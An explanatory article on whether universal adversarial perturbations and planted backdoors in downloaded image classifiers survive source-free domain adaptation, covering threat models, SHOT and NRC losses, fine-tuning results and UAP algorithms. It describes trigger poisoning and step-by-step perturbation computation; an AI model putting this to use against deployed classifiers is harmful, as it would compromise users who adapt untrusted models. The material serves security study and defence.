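# Transfer of adversarial perturbations and backdoors from source models during domain adaptation

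## Source models, target data and the two kinds of attack

Domain adaptation is a set of machine-learning methods for making a model that works on one kind of data work on another. Suppose a firm wants to recognise office equipment in pictures from its webcams. It has several hundred pictures and nobody to label them. Another company offers a classifier that it trained on labelled product photographs from an online shop. The firm downloads this classifier, the *source model*, adapts it to the webcam pictures and uses the result. The firm never receives the product photographs or any record of how the other company trained the classifier.

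Adaptation starts from the downloaded weights (the numbers a network learns in training), so a weakness in those weights can end up in the adapted model. Researchers have measured two that carry over. A *universal adversarial perturbation* (UAP) is one small pattern that changes a model's prediction on most of the images an attacker adds it to. A *backdoor* is a response that an attacker plants during training, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when a certain *trigger* appears in the input.

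### Adapting without the source data

The firm's basic problem is *domain shift*, a difference in distribution between the data used to train a model (the *source domain*) and the data it has to handle later (the *target domain*). *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (Saenko, Kulis and colleagues, 2010) attributes domain shift to changes in camera, resolution, lighting, background, viewpoint and post-processing. Its image collection matches the firm's case almost exactly, with Amazon product pictures and webcam pictures of 31 categories of office object, from backpacks to trash cans. The Amazon pictures have studio lighting and typically show an object from one standard viewpoint, while the webcam pictures are noisy, low in resolution and off in colour. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier that got 33% of the Amazon pictures right got only 3% of the webcam pictures right, about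 what random guessing would score.

Deep networks lose less accuracy, but they still lose some. In *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the Amazon pictures and found that it classified 76.9% of the webcam pictures correctly. Adapting it with their method, SHOT, raised this to 90.1%, a worthwhile gain of 13 points with no extra labelling.

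SHOT is a method for *unsupervised* domain adaptation, in which the source data have labels, the target data have none, and both usually share the same categories. Earlier unsupervised methods needed both sets of data at once, typically to align the network's internal features across the two domains. SHOT needs only the source model and the target data. Most authors call this *source-free domain adaptation*, some call it model adaptation, and the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses "source-data-free". NRC, another source-free method, encourages similar target images to receive the same label. Researchers have measured transferred attacks mostly on SHOT and NRC.

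Privacy is the usual reason for withholding source data. Liang and colleagues had in mind hospital records, personal phones and surveillance cameras. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) points to privacy law, in particular the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and *Noise May Contain Transferable Knowledge* (2025) adds confidentiality and copyright. Size is another, practical reason. For VisDA-C, a large benchmark of synthetic and real images, Liang and colleagues report that the compressed source data takes up 7,884.8 megabytes, about 46 times the trained model's 172.6.

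*Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that the approach has since spread from classification to image segmentation, object detection and medical imaging. It also warns that the approach only partly protects the provider's data from the user, because someone who holds a model's parameters may be able to reconstruct some of its training data from them (a model inversion attack). The approach does not protect the user from the provider.

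### Who controls what

Most of the direct evidence on attacks from the source side comes from two groups, both publishing in 2023. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptGuard*, tested UAPs and backdoors. Ahmed, Al Arafat and colleagues, in *SSDA* (short for Secure Source-Free Domain Adaptation), tested backdoors only, and set out what each party can reach:

| | Provider (possible attacker) | User (possible victim) |
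|---|---|---|
| Source data and source labels | yes | no |
| Source training | yes | no |
| Source model | yes | yes |
| Target data | no | yes |
| Target labels | no | no |
| Target training | no | yes |
| Target model | no | yes |

Only the source model appears in both columns. A malicious provider therefore has to make all changes to the model before delivering it, without seeing the target data or knowing how the user will adapt the model.

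The firm's lack of labels matters just as much, because without them it cannot measure its adapted model's accuracy on its own pictures or run many of the usual defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence, describes a trusted set of clean samples as the standard assumption in the field. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) is typical in giving the defender a small reference set from the same distribution as the model's training data. The firm has no such set, because its pictures come from a different distribution.

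This threat model gives the attacker a lot of power because the provider runs the whole training process, as in the supply-chain scenario described in *Robust Backdoor Removal*. In some other backdoor research, the attacker can only slip bad examples into someone else's training data. Full control over training is a realistic assumption for a stranger's model on a public repository, and researchers still use it. In *DSBA* (2026), the attacker provides a pretrained image encoder and controls both its architecture and its training. *DSBA* notes that its attack applies only when customers take an encoder from an untrusted source. The same limit holds for the backdoors that Ahmed and colleagues studied.

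Both attacks also require someone to get the pattern or trigger into the images that the deployed model receives, for instance by editing files or putting a sticker on an object. The table leaves out this requirement. Sheng and colleagues wrote their patterns straight into the image files, so their figures apply to an attacker who can already alter the model's input.

### What separates a universal perturbation from a backdoor

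Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, gave the definition that later work uses. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier f assigns to an image x. A pattern v is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

- ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, so that the pattern stays below a chosen size;
- P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, so that adding it changes the label for at least a chosen share of images from the distribution.

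In one set of experiments, they limited the perturbation v to changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can barely see. They computed one such perturbation for each of six well-known image networks. On images not used to compute them, the perturbations changed between 78% and 94% of the predicted labels. The networks had been trained normally, and nobody had tampered with them.

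To plant a backdoor, an attacker must train the model or at least tamper with its training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who downloads a model from an online repository and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a validation set. The attacker's model has to pass that check and still misbehave when the trigger is present. The paper's best-known example is a street-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when a particular sticker is on it. The basic method adds the trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels.

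Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", and for the user this is the most important difference from backdoors. If the firm has good reason to trust the provider and its data, it can largely stop worrying about backdoors. It still has to worry about UAPs, because anyone with a copy of the source model and some suitable images can compute one. For a model on a public repository, that includes everyone else who has downloaded it. An audit of the training data might find poisoned images, but it would not reveal a UAP, because computing one doesn't change that data.

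A backdoor also gives the attacker more control than a basic UAP, because the attacker chooses both the trigger and the wrong answer. With a basic UAP, the network's weaknesses determine both the pattern and the wrong answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their patterns pushed most images towards a few dominant labels that no one had specified.

Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial inputs. They argued that a neural network's purpose is to recognise some property of an input and treat inputs with that property differently. If they are right, a defence that makes a model insensitive to small perturbations would not necessarily remove a backdoor.

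The attacker prepares both attacks before delivering the source model. Most adversarial perturbations are specific to one image, so the attacker has to work with the victim's model again for each new image. A provider who has handed over the source model and has no access to the adapted one cannot do that. A UAP or a trigger needs no queries to the adapted model. The attacker prepares it once, and applying it can be as simple as one addition per image. *CD-UAP* (2020), which develops a variant that lets the attacker choose which classes to disturb, describes this advance computation as the practical advantage of universal attacks, and Sheng and colleagues chose to study universal attacks for much the same reason.

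This argument is weaker than it looks, because the provider can keep a copy of the source model and use it to compute image-specific perturbations. Sheng and colleagues tried this as a side experiment, changing each pixel value by at most 4. The accuracy of models adapted with SHOT on the OfficeHome benchmark fell from about 72% on clean images to 13.7%. An attacker who can see each image in advance and has time to run an optimisation on it therefore has a very strong attack that needs no access to the target model. Universal attacks suit an attacker who has neither the images nor the time, such as one who puts up a printed sticker and leaves.

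### Measuring an attack

Three measures recur in this research. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. *Attacked accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly with the perturbation or trigger added. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's target class.

For example, a model with a backdoor whose target class is "backpack" might be tested on ten webcam pictures, none of which shows a backpack. Without the trigger, the model classifies nine correctly, so clean accuracy is 90%. With the trigger on all ten, it classifies six as backpacks, one as another wrong class and three correctly, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 60% and attacked accuracy is 30%. If the adapted model then classifies two of the triggered pictures as backpacks, five as other wrong classes and three correctly, ASR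 drops to 20%. The model has not recovered, because attacked accuracy is still 30%.

Sheng and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) fell quickly early in adaptation, but the model assigned many of the affected images to other wrong classes, so they report accuracy instead. A low ASR still helps against an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, but it does not show that the model's accuracy has recovered.

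ASR can also mislead by overstating an attack's success. If the test set includes real backpacks, a clean model will label them as backpacks, and each one will count as a successful attack. With 31 categories of equal size, this creates a floor of about 3%. Ahmed and colleagues' definition does not exclude such images, so an ASR of 3% or 4% on this dataset may reflect no attack at all.

Many papers on UAPs report a *fooling rate*, the share of images whose predicted label changes. This differs from lost accuracy because an image the model already misclassified counts as fooled if its prediction changes to a different wrong label.

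Both groups tested the firm's case, adapting from Amazon pictures to webcam pictures with SHOT. Ahmed and colleagues planted three different backdoors in Amazon models. After adaptation, clean accuracy was between 88% and 90%, and ASR was between 93% and 100%. Sheng and colleagues used one of the same three attacks, Blended, which mixes a faint fixed image into the whole picture, and measured 90.8% clean accuracy and 4.1% attacked accuracy. A UAP did far less damage in the same case, lowering accuracy from 91.6% to 74.5%. The backdoored models were about as accurate on clean pictures as the model without a backdoor, so even a firm that paid for some labels and checked accuracy would probably not notice the backdoor.

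Four image benchmarks supply nearly all of the measurements:

- Office is the collection by Saenko and colleagues, with 31 categories in three domains (Amazon, webcam and digital SLR camera).
- OfficeHome has 65 categories of everyday object in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs.
- DomainNet126 is a larger set with 126 categories, again in four domains (clip art, paintings, real photographs and sketches).
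- VisDA-C has 12 categories, with 152,000 synthetic renderings as the source and 55,000 real photographs as the target.

Researchers write a task as source→target, so the firm's case is Amazon→Webcam. The target images in all four have labels, which the researchers withhold during adaptation and then use for scoring. A real user has no target labels and so can't score the adapted model this way.

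### Poisoned target data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the target data. In *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the source model is clean and the attacker supplies the unlabelled target images. This attacker cannot set any labels, has no access to the source model and does not know which adaptation method the user will run. The attacker therefore adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, identified from the true labels or with CLIP, a public model that matches images to text. During adaptation, the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. On OfficeHome, with the Blended trigger, the attack success rate averaged 80.8% after SHOT and 86.9% after NRC, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Cleaning the source model before adaptation does not prevent this attack,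 so a user who takes both the model and the images from strangers needs a separate defence against each threat.

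## What adaptation changes in the source model and what it leaves in place

Neither SHOT nor NRC includes a step for detecting attacks in the provider's weights. Whether an attack survives depends on how much ordinary training on clean target images changes the parts of the network that the attack relies on.

### How SHOT and NRC work

Liang and colleagues split the network into a *feature extractor*, which turns each picture into 256 numbers called its features, and a *classifier*, the last layer, which turns those features into a probability for each of K classes. To adapt the model, the user copies both parts, freezes the classifier and trains only the feature extractor. The classifier holds one weight vector per class, and source pictures of a class should have features close to that class's vector. If the classifier labels webcam pictures confidently after this training, their features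 have probably moved to where the features of the product photographs were.

SHOT encourages this with an *information-maximisation loss*. Let p_k(x) be the probability that the model gives to class k for a target picture x, and let p̄_k be the average of p_k(x) over all the target pictures. The loss is

L_IM = −E_x[ Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x) ] + Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

The first term gets smaller as the model becomes more certain about each picture, and the second gets smaller as the predictions spread more evenly over the classes. Without the second term, the model could reach a low loss by assigning every picture to the same class. In Liang and colleagues' tests on OfficeHome, average accuracy was 60.2% for the source model alone, 55.5% after training on only the first term, and 70.5% after training on both.

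The model can still become certain of the wrong answer. Suppose a picture belongs to the second of five classes and the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss will tend to push the first probability towards 1. To counter this, SHOT gives each picture a pseudo-label based on how the target pictures cluster. It computes a centre for each class by averaging the features of all target pictures, weighted by their predicted probability for that class, and labels each picture with the class of the nearest centre. It then recomputes the centres from these labels and labels the pictures again. It repeats the procedure once per epoch (one pass through the target data). With ŷ as a picture's pseudo-label, the full loss is

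L_SHOT = L_IM − β E_x[ log p_ŷ(x) ]

where β is 0.3 for the object benchmarks. The extra term brought the OfficeHome average to 71.8%.

NRC relies on neighbours instead of class centres. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, observed that target pictures of one class still lie close together in feature space even when the source classifier no longer fits them well. On one OfficeHome task, about 75% of the nearest neighbours had the correct predicted label. NRC stores the features and prediction of every target picture, finds each picture's nearest neighbours and rewards the model for agreeing with them:

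L_N = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j A_ij (s_j · p_i)

Here p_i is the model's current list of probabilities for picture i, and s_j is the stored list for one of its nearest neighbours, j. Their product is largest when all the probability in both lists is on the same class. The weight A_ij is 1 if i is also among j's nearest neighbours and 0.1 if it is not. NRC adds three smaller terms to this loss: one for agreement with neighbours of neighbours, one for agreement with the picture's own stored prediction, and one that spreads predictions over the classes, as in SHOT.

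SHOT and NRC reach similar accuracy on OfficeHome (72.2% for NRC), and NRC is three points ahead on VisDA-C. The more important difference for an attack is that SHOT never changes the classifier, while NRC trains it along with the rest of the model, at ten times the learning rate of the pretrained layers.

### A linear example

Every term in both losses depends on how the network handles clean target pictures. If the model classifies anything with a certain sticker on it as a backpack, neither loss increases, because no training picture has the sticker.

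Suppose a model with two features scores a picture as w·x, with w = (1, 5), and labels it "backpack" when the score is positive. Clean target pictures vary in the first feature but are always zero in the second. The attacker's trigger sets the second feature to 1.

Now train this model on clean pictures, with any loss ℓ that depends on a picture through its score s. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is

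∇_w ℓ = ℓ′(s) · (x₁, x₂) = ℓ′(s) · (x₁, 0)

Its second entry is zero for every clean picture, regardless of the labels or how long training lasts. Training may change the first weight, say from 1 to 1.4, but the second stays at 5.

A *student* is a new model that learns by copying the source model's scores on the same clean pictures. If its second weight starts at zero, that weight also gets no gradient and stays at zero. The student ends up with w = (1, 0) and matches the source model's scores exactly on every clean picture.

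| Input | Features | Source model (1, 5) | Fine-tuned model (1.4, 5) | Student (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2.8 | −2 |
| With trigger | (−2, 1) | 3 | 2.2 | −2 |
| With perturbation of 3 on the first feature | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |

The trigger still fools the fine-tuned model but has no effect on the student. The perturbation in the last row fools all three models because it acts on the feature they need for clean pictures. A UAP can carry over for roughly the same reason, since the adapted model still uses many of the source model's features and the student has learned them too. But a real UAP need not act only on such features, so part of its effect may work more like the trigger's.

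Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved a more general version for a network with two linear layers. They were studying accuracy on unfamiliar data and had no attacker in mind. Let B be the feature extractor, v the classifier, and X the training inputs, one per row, with outputs Y. The gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

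∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so gradient updates leave Bu, the features that u produces, unchanged. The model's response to u is v·Bu, so in this linear setting it stays exactly the same if the user freezes v, as in SHOT. If v is also trained, as in NRC, the response can change, but nothing in the loss pushes it towards zero.

Real backdoors seem to fit this pattern fairly well. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, examined backdoored networks for recognising faces, speech and traffic signs, and found neurons that were active on triggered inputs but stayed near zero on clean ones. They removed neurons from one late layer, starting with the least active on clean inputs, until clean accuracy dropped by about 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35%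 for traffic signs. So the backdoors relied heavily on neurons that clean inputs hardly activated. In the common ReLU network, where a neuron outputs zero for any negative input, a neuron that is inactive on all the training pictures gets no gradient from them.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that the channels (groups of neurons) behind conventional backdoors contribute very little on clean images. When student models learned to copy backdoored teachers on clean images, the trigger almost never worked on the students, although it worked nearly every time on the teachers.

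### Where the example breaks down

The example leaves out *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, including weights the data don't use. The effect is small at SHOT's settings. A firm that trains on 800 pictures for 15 epochs in batches of 64 makes just under 200 updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9, an unused weight shrinks by less than 2%, so the 5 in the example would end at about 4.9. Unused weights in the pretrained layers shrink even less, because the learning rate there is a tenth as large.

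*Batch normalisation* layers could matter more. They rescale each channel using its average and spread over the data, and adaptation replaces the source averages and spreads with those of the target pictures. A trigger's effect can therefore change even if no weight does. A trigger that acts on a channel will have twice the effect if that channel varies half as much on webcam pictures as on the provider's training data, and half the effect if it varies twice as much.

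The example's most serious simplification is that it separates the two features completely. In a deep network, the same channels usually respond to many things, and a trigger may use some that clean pictures also use. Training then changes the response to the trigger in a direction that depends on the clean pictures, so the result cannot be predicted from the example.

### Evidence from fine-tuning with labels

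Unlike the firm in the example, a defender with a small trusted set of clean, labelled images can fine-tune a backdoored model on it. If the example held in general, the backdoor would always survive this fine-tuning.

Three papers report attack success rates before and after plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They are *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Venkat Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025), *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023), and *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023). The percentage in each column heading is the share of training images the attacker poisoned.

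| Trigger | A and colleagues, 1% | Min and colleagues, 1% | Zhu and colleagues, mostly 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 88.9% → 8.4% | 100% → 99.8% | 93.8% → 1.7% |
| Blended (faint image over the whole picture) | 92.9% → 92.4% | 98.1% → 82.4% | 97.7% → 82.2% |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 89.0% → 83.9% | not in the table | 97.9% → 5.7% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 97.6% → 18.4% | not in the table | 98.9% → 1.3% |
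| SSBA (a different hidden pattern in each image) | not in the table | 79.5% → 30.2% | 97.1% → 90.0% |

Blended survived in all three. The other columns do not support what the first suggests, that fine-tuning removes patches and leaves whole-image patterns. Fine-tuning left Min and colleagues' BadNets backdoor untouched at the same poisoning rate, on the same dataset and with a similar network, possibly because their backdoor was stronger to begin with, at 100% against 88.9%. Even within A and colleagues' results, fine-tuning left BadNets at 51.8% on a traffic-sign dataset and at 89.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

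In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the Blended backdoor survived fine-tuning mainly because fine-tuning changed the network very little. The model already classified the clean images well and had little left to learn from them, so the gradients were very small and most neurons' weights barely changed. The gradients were about as small for neurons unrelated to the backdoor as for those most involved in it. In the linear example, by contrast, training changes the useful weight and leaves only the trigger's weight unchanged.

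That reason should apply less to domain adaptation, because the firm's source model still misclassifies many webcam pictures and so has plenty to learn from them. Adaptation should therefore change the model's features more than fine-tuning on familiar images does. Results from labelled fine-tuning may overstate how well a backdoor survives adaptation.

Min and colleagues point to the poisoning rate. They compared Blended models trained with 10% and 1% of the images poisoned. At 10%, the triggered images formed a cluster in feature space separate from the real images of the target class, while at 1% the two were mixed together. A classifier can learn to exclude a separate cluster, and retraining only the last layer brought ASR below 5% at the higher rates. When the images are mixed, the classifier cannot reject the triggered ones without also rejecting real ones.

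This does not contradict the linear example, where the trigger survives because it is separate from everything clean, since the separation here is of a different kind. Triggered images may form a distinct cluster and still use many of the channels that clean images use, so training on clean images can move the cluster. A backdoor seems to survive fine-tuning either when clean images do not activate it or when it lies so close to clean features that training cannot move one without the other.

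The poisoning rate cannot be the full explanation either. Min and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning works well against Blended and SSBA at poisoning rates of 10% or more. Zhu and colleagues, who used a 10% rate for Blended, found attack success rates of 82.2% and 90.0% after fine-tuning. Differences in learning rate or in the amount of clean data may account for the conflict, but neither paper settles it.

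Network design also affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor that the attacker writes directly into a network's final layers. After the defender fine-tuned those layers on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ASR stayed above 99% in a plain convolutional network and in a vision transformer, but fell from 93.5% to 40.3% in a ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as the one SHOT uses. In the convolutional network, clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one epoch while the backdoor still worked fully, so higher clean accuracy doesn't show that training has removed a backdoor. In language models, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others and left others intact.

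Min and colleagues trained the feature extractor while keeping the backdoored classifier frozen, as SHOT does, but with true labels. The features did not change enough to remove the backdoor, and they suggest that the frozen classifier limited the change. They then replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, froze them and trained the extractor again. For BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate, ASR fell to 3.2%, compared with 99.8% after plain fine-tuning. Over eight combinations of attack and poisoning rate, ASR averaged 15.1% instead of 74.4%, although clean accuracy was about three points lower than in the original model.

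The firm cannot copy this remedy, because it has no labels. A random classifier's outputs are not matched to classes such as "backpack", and SHOT relies on the provider's classifier for that matching. NRC lets the classifier change but starts it from the provider's values, so it is closer to plain fine-tuning. Sheng and colleagues found that both kinds of attack can survive SHOT and NRC.

### Classes that the target data lack

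*Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (Devalapally, Jain and colleagues, CVPR 2026) measured something similar without an attacker. The study was motivated by privacy, because a provider might want an adapted model to forget sensitive classes that are not needed in the target domain. The researchers took source models that had learned all the classes, adapted them on target data with three classes left out, and then tested them on target-domain pictures of those three.

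With SF(DA)², a recent source-free method, the adapted models correctly classified 58.1% of these pictures of the three classes on OfficeHome, 90.1% on Office and 38.7% on DomainNet126. With SHOT, they classified 24.7%, 68.0% and 39.6% correctly. Accuracy was zero if the source model had never seen the three classes, so all of this ability came from source training. Fine-tuning on target pictures of the remaining classes reduced the ability but left accuracies of 49.2%, 82.8% and 20.4%. When a model was adapted from one hospital collection of chest X-rays to another, the accuracy left after SF(DA)² was 16.0%.

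Like a trigger, a missing class does not appear in the adaptation data, yet the model can still respond to it afterwards. But pictures of a missing class share shapes and textures with the remaining classes, so adaptation may maintain or even improve the features needed to recognise them. It may not do the same for the features that detect a trigger. The results show that source-free adaptation does not by itself erase what the target data leave out, but they do not reliably indicate how much of a backdoor will survive. The gap between the two methods on OfficeHome, 58.1% against 24.7%, also suggests that how much survives depends on the method.

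## Universal perturbations computed on the source model

To attack with a UAP, the provider has to compute the pattern on the source model and the source pictures, then use it on a different model and different pictures. The only condition the provider can check concerns the source side. Sheng and colleagues apply the earlier definition of a UAP to the source model f_s and the source data D_s:

P_{x∼D_s}( f_s(x + v) ≠ f_s(x) ) ≥ ρ, with ‖v‖_∞ ≤ ξ

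where ρ is the fooling rate that the attacker wants and ξ is the size limit for the pattern v. The attacker would like the same to hold for the target model and the target data but has no way to test it. A pattern could meet the condition perfectly and do nothing to the adapted model.

The norm ‖v‖_∞ is the largest change to any pixel's red, green or blue value. Sheng and colleagues limit it to 10/255, which is 10 steps on the 0–255 scale, or about 4% of the full range.

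The limit applies to each value separately, so a pattern may change all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If each value changes by 10, the pattern's Euclidean norm (its overall length) is about 3,900. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report an average norm of about 50,000 for pictures in ImageNet, the large photo collection they tested on.

Small changes can have a large effect because a network adds up many of them. A linear score w·x changes by Σ w_i v_i when an attacker adds v to x. If each v_i has magnitude 10 and the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 10 Σ |w_i|. With random signs, most of the changes cancel. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a similar difference in a deep network, where a UAP of Euclidean length 2,000 changed 85% of the predicted labels and random patterns of the same length changed about 10%.

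### Two ways to compute the pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the pattern from small corrections, one picture at a time:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take a picture x_i. If the model already gives x_i + v a different label from x_i, go on to the next picture.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r that makes f(x_i + v + r) differ from f(x_i).
4. Add r to v, then bring the result back within the size limit. With a limit of 10 per value, this means clipping: a value of 13 becomes 10.
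5. Go through the pictures again until v changes the labels of a large enough share of them.

Step 3 has no exact solution for a deep network, so the algorithm uses a fast approximation. The algorithm compares the model's labels with each other, so it needs no true labels. The experiments used 10,000 pictures, but even 500 were enough to compute a pattern that changed a 1,000-class network's labels on more than 30% of new pictures.

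Shuffling the images used to compute a universal perturbation produces a different perturbation. Five perturbations computed for the same network were nearly orthogonal, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. A user who learns to filter out one could therefore still be vulnerable to many others.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a second network, a generator, to output the pattern. Their method is known as GAP. The generator G receives a fixed image of random noise, z, and the attacker scales its output to fit the limit:

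v = G(z) · min(1, ξ / ‖G(z)‖)

The attacker adds v to a batch of pictures, runs them through the model under attack and trains the generator to lower the loss

L = −log H(f(x + v), y)

H is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the true class y, which is large when the model gives y a low probability. Training changes only the generator's weights. After training, the attacker keeps the pattern and no longer needs the generator.

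At a limit of 10, GAP patterns changed 83.7%, 80.1% and 82.7% of labels on three ImageNet networks, compared with 78.8%, 77.8% and 78.9% for the older algorithm. With a limit on Euclidean length, however, the older algorithm changed more labels on ResNet-152 (88.5%, compared with 79.5% for GAP). GAP also has a targeted version, with the loss log H(f(x + v), t), which pushes every picture towards a class t that the attacker chooses. A targeted UAP therefore gives the attacker some of the control that would otherwise require a backdoor.

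### How much damage is left after adaptation

Sheng and colleagues computed both kinds of pattern on their source models and added them to target images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent without any defence. "UAP" here means the 2017 algorithm.

| Benchmark | Model | Clean | With UAP | With GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Source model | 59.4 | 17.9 | 22.8 |
| OfficeHome | After SHOT | 71.9 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
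| OfficeHome | After NRC | 71.8 | 38.8 | 37.6 |
| Office | Source model | 79.1 | 42.4 | 34.2 |
| Office | After SHOT | 88.8 | 69.2 | 57.6 |
| Office | After NRC | 88.1 | 61.9 | 53.2 |
| DomainNet126 | Source model | 56.5 | 33.9 | 25.7 |
| DomainNet126 | After SHOT | 66.8 | 57.4 | 46.3 |
| DomainNet126 | After NRC | 69.6 | 57.1 | 45.0 |

Adaptation reduces the damage in every case but never removes it. On OfficeHome, the UAP lowers accuracy by 41.5 points on the source model, 27.0 on the SHOT model and 33.0 on the NRC model. Adaptation helps much less against GAP, which lowers accuracy by 36.6 points on the source model, 31.4 on the SHOT model and 34.2 on the NRC model.

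On OfficeHome, the UAP damages the source models more than GAP does, but it damages the adapted models less. An attacker who tests both patterns on the source model and keeps the stronger one could therefore choose the pattern that is weaker against the adapted model.

NRC models lose more than SHOT models in all six comparisons. Only NRC retrains the classifier, so SHOT models should have lost more if the patterns worked mainly through the classifier. The weakness is therefore probably mostly in the feature extractor.

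The choice of perturbation makes a large difference in the firm's case. After adaptation with SHOT, accuracy on webcam pictures is 45.2% under GAP and 74.5% under the UAP.

The averages also hide large differences between domain pairs. These are the OfficeHome results for SHOT, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under the UAP second:

| Source | Target: Art | Target: Clip art | Target: Product | Target: Real world |
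|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | – | 56.5 → 46.4 | 78.0 → 52.1 | 81.3 → 53.3 |
| Clip art | 67.6 → 52.6 | – | 77.4 → 48.0 | 78.8 → 58.0 |
| Product | 68.2 → 45.4 | 54.9 → 30.3 | – | 82.6 → 45.4 |
| Real world | 74.0 → 34.9 | 58.6 → 37.3 | 84.4 → 34.7 | – |

The loss runs from 10 points (art to clip art) to 50 (real-world photographs to product pictures). It seems to be larger when the two domains are similar. The source model's accuracy before adaptation is a rough measure of similarity, and its correlation with the points lost is 0.74 over these twelve tasks. Part of this is because more accurate models have more accuracy to lose, and the correlation falls to 0.47 when the loss is measured as a share of clean accuracy. With twelve tasks and only four source domains, this is suggestive at best, but the Office results fit the pattern. Webcam and digital SLR pictures are very similar. A webcam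 model classifies 97.6% of the SLR pictures correctly without adaptation, and the adapted model loses 37.5 points to the UAP. From SLR to Amazon pictures, where the unadapted model scores 61.6%, the loss is only 7.2 points.

A likely reason is that a model needs to change less when the domains are close. Before adaptation, the UAP lowers the accuracy of the clip-art and real-world source models by about the same amount, 46 and 47 points on average. After SHOT, it lowers the accuracy of the clip-art models by 22 points and that of the real-world models by 37.

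A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the perturbation was weak to begin with. In adaptation from clip art to paintings on DomainNet126, the UAP lowers the SHOT model's accuracy by only 2.2 points, but it lowered the source model's by only 4.4. GAP lowers the same SHOT model's accuracy by 21.7 points.

### Why the pattern still works

Universal perturbations may transfer because the adapted model keeps many of the source model's weights, especially in its early layers. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, Ban and Dong (2022) measured how far each layer's weights moved when they fine-tuned three pre-trained networks on new tasks. The layers nearest the input moved least, because they detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any kind of picture. A perturbation that disrupts these layers in the source model should therefore disrupt them in the adapted model too.

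Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested the effect of shared weights with image-specific perturbations. They trained a small network on one set of handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on another and attacked it with perturbations computed on the original. The fine-tuned network got only 17.5% of the digits right, while a network trained from scratch on the second set got more than 80% right under the same kind of attack. When the two networks shared only a starting point, a third network trained on house numbers, accuracy was 70.6%. Perturbations also transferred better between similar domains, as on OfficeHome.

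Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, offer a different explanation: a universal perturbation contains its own features, which are strong enough to dominate the picture's. They recorded a network's *logits*, the raw scores it gives all the classes before converting them into probabilities, for a picture alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together. They then measured whether the picture's logits or the perturbation's correlated better with those of the combination.

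They first tried this method on the sums of 1,000 pairs of ordinary pictures. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two pictures, and the correlations correctly predicted which one in 96% of those cases. They then tested a UAP designed to make the network classify pictures as "sea lion". The logits for the perturbed picture correlated strongly with those for the UAP alone and hardly at all with those for the original picture. An untargeted UAP also dominated the picture, but less strongly. They write that "images behave like noise" to a universal perturbation. With image-specific perturbations, the picture dominated instead.

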